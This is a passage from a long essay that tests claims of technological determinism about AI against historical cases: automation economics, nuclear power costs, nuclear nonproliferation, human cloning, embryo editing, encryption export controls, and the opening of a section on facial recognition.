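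Dafoe also tried to settle an old disagreement among historians. Those who study an invention closely, such as the bicycle, find people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning designs, and its modern form doesn't look inevitable. At a larger scale, the patterns are much steadier. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to roughly their prewar paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. Dafoe thinks both accounts can be right because they describe history at different scales.

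Dafoe's mechanism implies that technology should spread faster when competition is fiercer. Milner and Solstad tested this on two centuries of data in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when world power was less concentrated in a few states, and they concluded that changes in this concentration caused changes in the speed of adoption. That supports Dafoe, but it also means that the pressure to adopt a technology, unlike gravity, varies with how countries relate to each other.

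*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competition between companies. In the model, a company that replaces workers keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because its former workers also stop buying from other companies.

Suppose ten equal companies can each save $1 million by automating. Each time one automates, its laid-off workers spend less, which costs the industry $3 million, or $300,000 per company. Any one company therefore gains $700,000 by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves $1 million and loses $3 million, leaving every owner $2 million worse off. More competition makes this problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. With only two companies, each would bear half the loss from its own layoffs, or $1.5 million, and neither would automate.

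A tax on automation can change this. If the government charges a company $2.7 million for automating, equal to the damage its layoffs do to the other nine companies, automation that saves $1 million is no longer profitable. Automation that saves $4 million still is, and it should be, because the savings exceed the total damage. In this model the incentives are as powerful as Barnett and colleagues suppose, yet a single law redirects them. A determinist could answer that foreign companies don't pay the tax and will undercut those that do. This is Dafoe's mechanism again, now operating between countries, so the tax would work best if rival countries adopted it together.

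It is harder to know whether companies are already in the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that employers cited AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other reason. But a company short of money may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI.

### Whether a technology arrives at all

Determinists and their critics often argue about different claims, because "the path is fixed" can mean that a technology will arrive at some point, that it will arrive at a certain time and in a certain order, or that people will use it in a certain way. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims.

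The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this part of determinism carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. On this view, neglecting a technology only delays the capability, because general progress in tools and knowledge will one day make the technology achievable with very little effort or open another route to the same capability.

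Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent worldwide ban on fully autonomous AI would be an example of the second.

The conjecture is broader than the Mechanize essay's argument because it doesn't require a technology to give anyone an advantage over rivals. But it sets no date, and it concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. For example, people could gain the ability to send a message across an ocean in minutes by laying a cable or by inventing radio. Bostrom also allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions.

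In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes even the claim that economic incentives determine which technologies arrive. He cofounded Workshop Labs, which is building AI for individual users, so he has a commercial stake in the path not being fixed. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations share. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts.

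Some historians say the Aztecs didn't use carts because they lacked suitable draft animals. A determinist can accept this, since a cart is less useful with nothing to pull it. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts. That is true, but on steep or rough ground a porter may do just as well, so the lack of carts doesn't show that the Aztecs passed up a large advantage.

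Drago's more important complaint is that nothing could prove the determinists wrong. If a society lacks a useful technology, they can say it needed more time, and Mexico City does have wheeled vehicles today. But Europeans brought them, so this doesn't show that the Aztecs would have built their own. The exceptions in the essay have the same weakness, because determinists can decide whether a technology's advantage was decisive by looking at whether people developed it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who judges the advantage only after seeing the outcome. AI is a better test, because Barnett and colleagues named it before the outcome was known.

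Economic incentives explain single decisions less easily than they explain missing carts. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, and his superiors might have launched missiles in response.

Determinists usually reply that such accidents even out over the centuries. That holds for the telephone, because Gray was ready if Bell failed, but not for a nuclear war, which could have ended most scientific research for a very long time, with nobody ready to undo the damage. Whether research continues, as Bostrom's condition requires, may therefore depend on one person's actions on one night. As long as civilization survives, though, the record supports the limited claim that if several competitors badly want a technology and can build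 it, one of them probably will.

### When it arrives, and in what order

Bostrom compares the future to a traveler whose location may be impossible to predict an hour after she sets out, though everyone can predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Barnett and colleagues go much further, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what people choose now.

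History gives little support to the claim that economic incentives fix the path of technology. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a machine that tracked the movements of the heavens, and according to Drago nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Neither case shows that these technologies could have stayed lost forever, but delays of more than a thousand years suggest that incentives do not closely determine when a technology arrives.

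The order can matter because later inventions build on earlier ones. Evan Zimmerman (2026), writing in *Palladium Magazine*, accepts that technology has an internal logic but argues that the entire direction of a civilization can change where the tech tree branches. This is path dependence, in which the later states of a process depend on early events, including small ones. Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate it, for example when they claim that electric cars or wind and solar power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment.

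Drago thinks renewable energy shows that. Governments subsidized wind and solar power when fossil fuels were cheaper. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and it can now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues could answer that energy is the field where they allow people a choice, because it has so many substitutes, and that solar panels would have become cheap eventually anyway. Even if they would have, the damage from climate change depends on how much coal people burn in the meantime, so a thirty-year delay would have mattered a great deal.

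AI's timing also depended on decisions that profit doesn't easily explain. Google published the transformer design, which its competitors then used. Wealthy donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a nonprofit and could offer them no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though, according to Drago, most people inside the company didn't expect it to succeed. The essay's figures are consistent with this. GPT-4 arrived two years after the necessary compute was available, which suggests that developers use chips soon after they get them, but this doesn't explain why so many AI chips existed by 2020 and not by 2010 or 2030.

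Mechanize's existence is evidence that timing is open, since nobody can accelerate a technology whose date is fixed. Drago compares its founders to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. The founders answer that full automation will bring medical cures and enormous wealth, so sooner is better even if it is inevitable. To hold that position consistently, they have to give up the claim that choices can't affect the date. Anyone who expects more harm than good from an early arrival can use the same reasoning to argue for delay.

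New technologies also take time to spread. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's economic effects will probably take decades because people, organizations and laws adapt slowly. They compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working. On this view, institutions control how fast AI is adopted. A hospital can't rely on an AI doctor, however good it is, until regulators, insurers and the hospital's own staff agree.

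The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes a similar view of competition between countries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes him as saying that the most important factor between the United States and China is how well each spreads AI through its economy "over many decades".

Barnett and colleagues have two possible replies. An AI that could do a whole job might replace the worker with much less reorganization than factories needed for electric motors. And if Ding is right, countries whose institutions obstruct AI will fall behind those whose institutions don't, so competition will eventually weaken those obstacles. Both replies have some force, but an AI that takes over a whole job still has to satisfy whoever is legally responsible for its mistakes, and competition between countries can take a generation to change a licensing law.

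The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because a computer can check a proof without anyone's permission, while most paid work involves customers, colleagues and rules.

### How people use it

The case for determinism is weakest on how people use a technology, which Barnett and colleagues accept can be regulated to some extent. Bostrom made the general point that obtaining a capability doesn't determine how, or even whether, people will use it, because that also depends on laws, customs, individual choices and chance.

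*Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar case from a determinist position. It accepts that the way people produce things shapes their society. For example, growing rice requires neighbors to share irrigation and agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat on its own. But it objects to comparing humanity to a stream that must run down to the valley floor, since plenty of the world's water is in clouds, lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

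The essay's best example is the end of British rule. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but in India independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who predicted only that all four would become independent would have been right but missed almost everything that mattered to the people living there.

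Barnett himself has described how badly full automation could go. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of crashing below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Barnett and colleagues expect people to live on welfare payments, investments and charity instead, and point out that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. Drago answers that governments do this while they still depend on their citizens' work. Many states that live on oil revenue don't need that work, and they treat their people poorly.

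Economic incentives could also push politics toward repression. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a society in which automation raises the owners' share of income, and greater inequality makes workers more likely to revolt. A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, share the gains or repress protest. Repression reduces the threat of revolt, which allows more automation, and more automation makes repression more useful to the owners. In the model, the economy tends toward repression in the long run unless the threat of revolt is very weak.

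This route to AI-Dystopia doesn't require anyone to plan it. It depends on the assumption that the state serves the owners of capital, so it is a warning about who controls the government, not a forecast for every country. Democracies aren't automatically safe, because in the same model, growing capital and automation make the owners more willing to support a coup.

All of these models assume that competitors cannot cooperate. Humanity coordinates badly now, but governments might get better at it, perhaps with AI systems that help them predict a policy's results, negotiate with rivals and check that everyone keeps their promises. They may not have enough time, though, because international institutions have taken generations to build and AI may transform the economy within a decade or two.

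Still, rivals have sometimes changed their own incentives without trusting each other much. The United States and Russia have far fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War, and no country has used one in war since 1945. The bomb's arrival more or less fits determinism, but how governments handled it afterwards was much harder to predict.

### A prediction that history can test

Barnett and colleagues make one testable prediction, that nobody will stop the development of a technology that gives its users "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. Their discussion of nuclear power suggests that the prediction applies only if no alternative works about as well for nearly the same price.

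A counterexample would therefore be a technology that people knew how to build, that promised a large and early advantage with no good substitute, and that every capable country nevertheless gave up. It would also have to stay undeveloped long enough to count as more than a delay. The essay doesn't specify how many years that is, though it says one generation is too short to draw much from the case of human cloning. Without a limit, even a ban that lasted two centuries, or six to seven generations, could count as a delay.

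To test the prediction fairly, one has to estimate a technology's advantage before checking whether the ban worked. Silk, for example, was immensely valuable, yet China kept the secret of making it from the Mediterranean world for roughly six centuries after Romans began buying the cloth. Someone who looked only at the profits would say the prediction clearly failed. Barnett and colleagues could reply that silk made its producers rich without letting them overwhelm anybody, but that reply is convincing only if they would have said the same before knowing how long the secret lasted.

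Whether the prediction applies to AI depends largely on how quickly AI would give a country an advantage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economic gains will take decades to spread, a country without fully autonomous AI would fall behind slowly. By the essay's standard, AI would be closer to human cloning than to nuclear weapons, and a ban might hold for a long time. If the first country to build such systems gained a decisive military advantage within months, the prediction would apply fully. A ban would then last only as long as every government capable of breaking it believed that the others were keeping it.

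## Nuclear power, human cloning and encryption: what bans and rules achieved

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear power and human cloning as the exceptions to their prediction, because nuclear power has good substitutes and the benefits of human cloning would come slowly. They cite strong encryption as an example of failed restraint. The US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s, and they write that those efforts collapsed within five years.

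The essay was written after the outcome of each case was known, so the outcomes alone can't confirm its prediction. But the details can show whether substitutes and benefits that were slow to arrive explain the outcomes, or whether laws had more effect than the essay claims.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities in the United States had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show. The accident, which many people assume ended the construction of nuclear plants in the country, happened on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant lost cooling water and part of its core melted.

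| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1970 | 117 | 0 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

US utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. About 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013).

Part of the reason was that demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Suppose a utility in 1973 expected demand to grow 7% a year for the 12 years it might take to finish a reactor. It would plan to supply 2.25 times as much electricity by 1985. If demand grew only 3% a year, it would need 1.43 times as much, and many of the planned plants would be unnecessary. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, also reported that the cost of building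 a reactor had more than doubled and average construction time had risen from seven years to twelve.

Between 1979 and 2003, nobody in the United States ordered a new nuclear reactor, but the amount of electricity produced by nuclear power tripled. Capacity doubled as utilities finished plants they had already begun, and operators learned to run their reactors at 88% of full output instead of 58%.

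### France and South Korea

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it in one night and pay no interest. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) collects figures from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The costs below are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

| Country | Overnight cost | Construction time |
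|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, nearly $11,000 for some plants finished after 1979 | 40–60 months, later 150–200 |
| France | Modest increases within its main series of reactors, larger ones with each new design | 65–90 months for the main series |
| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor, $1,690 for two begun in 1997, then $1,762–$2,061 | 50–58 months, later 72–79 |

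France began with a proven American design, and one national utility built it repeatedly. South Korea chose a single standard design in 1984, and one state-owned company built it repeatedly. In the United States, four manufacturers sold dozens of designs to many utilities. Pielke concludes that American costs rose because of policy choices and that other policies could have kept them down.

The data are weaker than the table suggests. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, pointed out that South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility and that no independent auditor had checked them. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Overnight costs also exclude interest, which grows with delay. Suppose a utility spends $4 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 8% interest.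 Interest adds about $0.9 billion if the work takes five years and about $2.7 billion if it takes twelve.

Costs also fell in China. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France, but halved in China by the early 2000s and then stayed about the same. Chinese manufacturers had learned to make parts that China used to import, some of them for half the price. But independent checks of Chinese costs are scarce. Construction times are easier to verify, since outsiders can see when a plant starts producing power. China typically finishes a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States.

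Koomey and colleagues are among the harshest critics of the 2016 study, but they agree with it that each country has its own cost trend, which depends on its institutions, laws and technology. The physics of fission does not explain why American reactors became ten times as expensive.

France and South Korea also had little oil or gas of their own, while the United States had plenty of coal and gas. The countries with the poorest substitutes kept building nuclear plants, which fits the prediction well. France came to get almost 80% of its electricity from nuclear power.

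### How much of the cost came from regulation

US regulators had 21 guides on acceptable ways to design and build a reactor in 1971 and 143 by 1978. Many of the new requirements applied to plants already under construction, so workers sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. The changes came faster after the Three Mile Island accident. Plants that were under construction at the time and opened later had a median overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) 2.8 times that of earlier plants, according to Pielke.

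IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 estimate that new rules had raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, before the accident. It also describes a survey from the same period, which found that construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. New rules probably caused some of the waiting and confusion, but the lack of tools was also a management problem.

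*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt to separate the causes. It divided the cost of a standard plant into 61 parts and found that indirect costs, such as engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Pielke attributes these costs largely to regulation. The study's records mention new safety rules, but also poor planning, inflexible quality checks and low morale.

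They could separate the causes more exactly for one structure, the containment building, which is an airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting work, and about 30% from research and redesign. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. IFP applies the 30% for safety oversight to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the calculation covers only this building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the total. Even for the building, 30% probably underestimates the cost of safety, because the redesign was partly meant to make the reactor safer.

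Costs also varied widely under the same federal rules. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was under construction during the accident, yet its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four of the most common standard reactor designs in the United States as utilities built more of them.

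Some of the rules responded to real physical dangers, which exist whatever level of safety a government decides to demand. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of electrical cables. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, cites the fire as experience that justified stricter standards. Regulators had also approved early designs without considering earthquakes.

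Nuclear power therefore fits the prediction but also weakens it. No US law banned reactors, but regulation helped to make them expensive, and utilities bought coal and gas plants instead. Coal was a better substitute partly because regulation had raised the price of reactors. If rules can make people switch by raising a technology's price, more technologies have substitutes than the essay suggests.

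### Data centers bring reactors back

The United States is trying to restart three closed nuclear plants with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans (McDermott, 2026, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*). All three closed before their licenses expired, largely because their electricity cost too much. No commercial reactor is known to have restarted after its owner began to decommission it.

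One of them is at Three Mile Island, where the reactor that the accident did not damage ran until 2019. Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years, and the owner, Constellation Energy, hopes to restart it in 2027. Google has a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which should reopen by early 2029. The Palisades plant in Michigan is the furthest along. Its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted. Together the three plants would supply 2.25 gigawatts, a little over half of what a training run of 10^28 operations would need on H100 chips.

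The physics of these reactors hasn't changed since they closed, but technology companies will now pay extra for large amounts of steady, carbon-free power, and they want it soon. Coal, gas and wind were good enough substitutes for the utilities of the 1980s and 2010s, but not for these buyers.

It is less clear whether demand would have reopened the plants without government help. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told McDermott that the loans were a waste because companies already had every reason to restart the reactors. But Michigan had to urge the owner of Palisades to reopen the plant, and the state paid some of the cost.

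New reactors are also moving forward. In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). Small modular reactors are meant to be cheaper because factories can make more of their parts. Rowe's *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (2026) linked the approval to the race by utilities and technology companies for new sources of power. In November the NRC issued a permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026), so data centers aren't the only customers.

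A permit doesn't guarantee a working plant. The owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Two others, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear power is an option again in the US, but so far only a limited one. The Energy Information Administration projects that US nuclear capacity will stay roughly level until 2050 while its share of electricity falls from 17% to between 12% and 15%.

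### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control a technology. International efforts did not completely stop these weapons from spreading. Nine countries now have them, including North Korea, which joined the main treaty against their spread and then left it.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than people once feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later, and almost every country eventually joined. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work that could have led to a bomb, then stopped.

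Kennedy's number was only a guess, so we can't credit the treaty with the whole difference. Some governments might never have wanted such an expensive weapon. Others had an alliance with the United States, whose promise to defend them was a kind of substitute for a bomb. The treaty was also easier to enforce because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors can visit and satellites can often find.

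The prediction still holds, since the technology exists and several countries kept it. But it doesn't cover how many countries have nuclear weapons, and the difference between nine and 25 matters enormously.

### Human cloning

In 1996, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell, and put the embryo into another sheep. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 eggs made this way.

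Barnett and colleagues date the feasibility of human cloning to about a generation ago, presumably because of Dolly the sheep. That is probably too early. Researchers in Oregon first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. In 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They got two live births from 79 embryos and had to use cells from a fetus. Two more monkeys, cloned from adult cells, died soon after birth. For much of the time since Dolly, attempts to clone a person would probably have failed, so the absence of human clones in those years doesn't show restraint.

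Many governments banned reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a baby, anyway. Britain outlawed it in 2001. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it the same year, and almost no government wanted to defend it. The treaty failed because the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity.

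Law can't fully explain the absence of human clones. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, and many states have none either, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asserts that any attempt would need its approval. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence, and nobody has verified a human clone since.

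Animal cloning makes it easier to separate distaste for cloning from lack of demand. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000, and the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament in 2016 riding six clones of the same mare. People will pay for clones when they can own the result and use it within a few years. A cloned child could not be owned, would take two decades to grow up, and might not share the original's interests. Infertile couples who want a child have IVF, donors and adoption.

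That supports Barnett and colleagues' view that cloning offers no quick advantage. But distaste and the risk to the child were also strong deterrents, because a doctor who produced a dozen miscarriages and a sick baby would lose their career and probably face prosecution. The history doesn't show which of these would have been enough alone.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing is a better test because someone has done it. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person carries the change and can pass it on. It became much easier in 2012, when researchers showed how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies.

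In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He wanted to disable a gene called CCR5 to protect them from HIV, which their father had. But doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm before IVF, so the girls gained very little for the risk. A third edited child was born the next year.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China's earlier guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos without setting a clear criminal penalty, so the legislature made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison. In the seven years after He's announcement,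 nobody confirmed another case.

In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed policies in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for such pregnancies, but this restriction is unusually fragile because it is a clause in the yearly budget and lapses unless Congress renews it.

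Demand for embryo editing is also small for a mathematical reason. If both parents carry one copy of a faulty recessive gene, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies and the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. Doctors can therefore test the embryos and implant a healthy one without editing. Editing adds something only for the rare couples whose embryos would all be affected, or for parents who want traits that neither can pass on.

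Some investors are now betting on that second group, or at least on a larger market than rare diseases provide. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and Manhattan Genomics started with a similar aim. Preventive promised not to begin pregnancies until research showed the method was safe. If editing someday gave children large advantages in health or intelligence, embryo testing would no longer be an adequate substitute, and parents would want editing long before their country benefited from it. So far, the restraint has held mainly while editing had little to offer.

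It is also hard to know how well the restrictions on editing human embryos have held. Many fertility clinics could obtain the equipment, and an edited baby looks like any other. He Jiankui's experiment became public because he wanted recognition for it, whereas a doctor who wanted only money might have kept quiet.

### Encryption as a weapon

If factoring large numbers is hard now, it was equally hard in ancient Greece, but people then lacked the idea of using such difficulty for public-key encryption. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA the following year.

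James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had already made essentially the same discoveries between 1970 and 1974 at GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, which kept them secret until 1997. This is a strong example of the multiple discovery that determinists emphasize, because one government's complete secrecy delayed the public discovery by only a few years.

Controlling the use of encryption was more effective. US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned organizers of academic conferences that discussing new encryption methods might break the law. In the 1990s the government routinely approved exports only of software with short keys, typically 40 bits.

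American browsers often came in two versions, one with 128-bit keys for domestic users and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 machines to break one in three and a half hours. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^23 years.

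Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already made this distinction hard to maintain. In 1991 he released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but federal investigators dropped Zimmermann's case in January 1996 after about three years, without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which people could legally export and scan into a computer.

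The Clipper chip was an attempt to allow strong encryption of telephone calls while letting the police decrypt them. The White House announced it in April 1993. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two halves and gave to two agencies. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing that call's encryption key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authorization could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen.

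In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then have strongly encrypted conversations that the police couldn't decrypt. Few people wanted the chip anyway, since buying one was voluntary and competing products had no government key. The project was effectively dead by 1996.

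Courts also began to question the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because the government required a license before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that his source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that code was protected. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and American companies complained that the rules were sending their customers abroad. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of most commercial encryption with keys of any length.

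A substitute helps a restriction work if it replaces the restricted technology, but defeats the restriction if it replaces only the supplier. Coal made it easy to give up nuclear reactors. But foreign encryption software made the American limits pointless, because a buyer in Germany who couldn't get strong encryption from California could get it from Finland. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar failure in the early nineteenth century, when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and smugglers took the designs abroad.

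The restrictions also lasted longer than the essay suggests. Clipper failed within about three years, but the export limits stayed in place until nearly seven years after its announcement, more than two decades after the discovery of RSA. During that time, intelligence agencies could read a great deal of foreign traffic that strong encryption would have hidden. The old export rules were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that many web servers accepted the weak keys designed for those rules and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

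In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for stored files, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to such files. Anyone in Britain can still encrypt a file with free software, but most people use whatever their phone provides. A government can therefore affect the privacy of millions by pressuring a few large companies.

### Where AI fits

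| Technology | Substitutes | Visibility | Who can do it | Size and speed of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Many | Very high | Utilities and governments | Moderate, over decades |
| Nuclear weapons | None, except a protector's weapons | High while making the material | Dozens of governments | Decisive and immediate |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Good for nearly all parents | Low | Many clinics and laboratories | Small so far, after a generation |
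| Strong encryption | None for private messages online | Almost none | Anyone with a computer | Large and quick |
| Advanced AI | People, or weaker AI | High for large training runs, low for copies | Few can build the best, many can run a copy | Very large, speed disputed |

No single factor explains the outcomes. Cloning and embryo editing are hard to detect and many people could attempt them, yet restraint has mostly lasted because few people wanted what they offered. Nuclear weapons offer a decisive advantage, but the number of countries that have them has stayed small, partly because inspectors could monitor a few essential materials. Encryption was almost the hardest case to regulate because nearly everyone had a use for it and copying it cost nothing.

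AI has more substitutes than it seems. People already do most of the work that companies want to automate, and a country that banned the most capable systems could still use weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues would answer that neither people nor weaker systems will remain competitive. The history of nuclear power suggests that whether they do depends partly on law, because licensing and liability rules can make an autonomous system more expensive than a person with a good tool. Drago wants companies to build those tools now, while workers still have the money to buy them. He warns that if too many people lose their jobs first, tools for workers could end up like nuclear energy, feasible but too expensive to compete.

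The largest AI training runs, like reactors, are hard to hide. Nobody can conceal a four-gigawatt data center, and very few factories make the most advanced chips. But a trained model is a file, and if its developer publishes it or a thief steals it, controlling it becomes much more like controlling PGP. Regulators can therefore use some of the methods that worked for uranium to control training, but rules on copying models face the same problems that defeated the export controls on encryption.

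The number of developers at the frontier is also small, which makes an agreement easier to reach, but these developers want to continue. American utilities were often relieved to cancel reactors they no longer needed, and cloning never had a large industry behind it. AI companies have investors and customers who expect better models, so they are more like the software companies that fought the encryption rules. The size of the advantage AI offers is another reason to expect resistance, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it will take decades to spread.

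The comparison with all these technologies fails in two respects. First, it is usually clear whether a child is a clone or a machine is a reactor, but AI ability increases gradually and covers many kinds of work, so lawmakers have to choose a threshold. Second, AI can help people get around that threshold. AI systems already help researchers find more efficient ways to train their successors, whereas reactors played no part in designing cheaper reactors.

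If governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model two and a half years later with about 290 H100 chips instead of 29,000. Inspectors would then have to find hardware that fits in a large room rather than a facility the size of a power plant.

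## Facial recognition: one capability under different laws

Governments have regulated how people use AI for longer than they have tried to limit its development, and facial recognition is one of the best-documented cases. Companies in China, Japan, Europe and the United States sell systems of similar accuracy, so technology alone can't explain why police and businesses use them very differently from one country to the next.

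### How a computer matches faces

A neural network converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system calculates how similar their lists are and reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold.

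A one-to-one comparison checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone. A one-to-many search compares a face with every face in a database, which may include photos of millions of people who never agreed to be in it. Most political disputes about facial recognition concern one-to-many searches.

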